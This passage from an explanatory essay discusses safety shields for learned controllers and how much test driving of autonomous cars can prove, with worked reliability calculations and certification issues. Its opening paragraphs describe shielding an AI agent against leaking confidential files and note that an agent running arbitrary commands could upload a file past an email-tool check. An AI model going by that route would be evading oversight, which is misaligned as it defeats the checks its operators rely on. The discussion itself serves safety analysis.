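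Copying makes the symbol even harder to maintain. If the agent reads a confidential spreadsheet and writes a summary, the summary is a new file with a new name. A cautious shield could treat everything the agent writes after reading a confidential file as confidential. This would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer email a customer anything it wrote afterward. The shield that tracked every possible state had the same problem with TaxiNet.

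The text of a tool call may also not make its effect clear. An agent that can run arbitrary commands could upload a file without using the email tool, and determining what a program will do is much harder than reading an email address. A designer can avoid this problem by offering only a few tools with simple effects, but this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

### What test driving can establish

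If nobody can prove that perception is right, a team could instead drive the complete car until the record shows that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how long this would take. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without causing a failure, in this case a death. If it drives n miles without one, the confidence that it is at least that reliable is

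C = 1 − Rⁿ,

which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, n is about 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to reach that total.

This best case assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.

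Testing the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Fleets have also grown since Google tested 55 cars in 2015. At the same pace per car, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. Test driving can therefore provide good evidence about a large fleet, but much of that evidence comes after the cars are on public roads.

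The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and agrees that accident-free driving takes a long time to prove much if it is the only evidence. Suppose the team changes the software every month and counts only the miles since the last change. The fleet of 100 cars drives 1.8 million miles between changes. If no one dies, the team can conclude only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Software can change often during development. Edwards Air Force Base counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the X-62A's 21 test flights.

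Fulton and colleagues conclude that a purely statistical case for safety is intractable, and that fully autonomous systems might never reach the road if it were the only option. That conclusion is too strong if some of the old evidence still applies after an update, as it usually does when the change is small and unrelated to what that evidence covers. But then someone has to show, using more than the record of miles driven, that the change has no wider effects.

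A conditional guarantee can greatly shorten testing. Suppose a proof rules out fatal collisions as long as every perception error stays within a margin, and one in a thousand violations of that margin leads to a death. Violations must then be rarer than 1.09 per 100,000 miles to keep the death rate below that of human drivers. Driving 275,000 miles without a violation would show this with 95% confidence, by Kalra and Paddock's formula, and 100 cars could cover that distance in less than five days.

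To achieve this saving, the cars would need better instruments during the test to detect every violation, including those involving objects that the ordinary detector missed. The figure of one in a thousand would need its own evidence, and the proof would have to cover other causes of fatal collisions, such as wet roads. Still, if a car with such a proof crashed, investigators could exclude the possibility that the learned policy had chosen an action that the rule forbids. They could then compare the recorded symbolic state with the true positions and check the brakes and the road.

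### Obstacles that would remain with perfect perception

Perception can't be the whole reason these methods have been adopted slowly, because some of the other problems, such as excessive caution, also appear in experiments with a state oracle. Heck and colleagues give their shields the true state and still find that classical shields may block most actions. They also tried a shield that starts from the worst case and permits more risk as the agent takes safe actions, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their more permissive shields keep the guarantee, but building them can require many recorded histories.

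Modeling motion is another obstacle. Osipychev and colleagues allowed for errors in their own aircraft's motion by limiting its turn rate to 3 degrees per second when training the network, although the Cessna can turn at 5. The other aircraft was harder to model. They assumed that there was only one and that it would neither change course nor react. GPS and ADS-B can report its position but not its pilot's intentions.

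The perception problem is part of the reason shielding can require so much computation. A classical shield needs little computation once it has the true state, but Scarbro and Mangal's interval beliefs were too slow for their larger tasks. A designer who drops the state oracle may therefore replace an unrealistic assumption with a calculation that the vehicle can't finish in time.

Certification rules are hard for any neural network to meet, whatever its inputs. Cofer explains that aviation standards require developers to trace software back to its requirements and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither check works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and a few tests can exercise the whole network. As first steps, Cofer proposes certifying networks whose failure would have only minor effects, and networks with a small number of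 well-defined numerical inputs, "not images". The second group could include even the most safety-critical functions.

Demand for machine learning is weakest where the symbolic state is easiest to obtain. Cofer notes that simple applications, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance logic, do not need it, because conventional methods exist and a neural network mainly saves memory or computing time. Machine learning is most useful for perception, which Cofer also calls the hardest part to verify. Better perception guarantees would therefore probably make little difference to a controller that already has reliable gauges. They would matter far more for a car in traffic, although its designers would still need a good model of pedestrian behavior.
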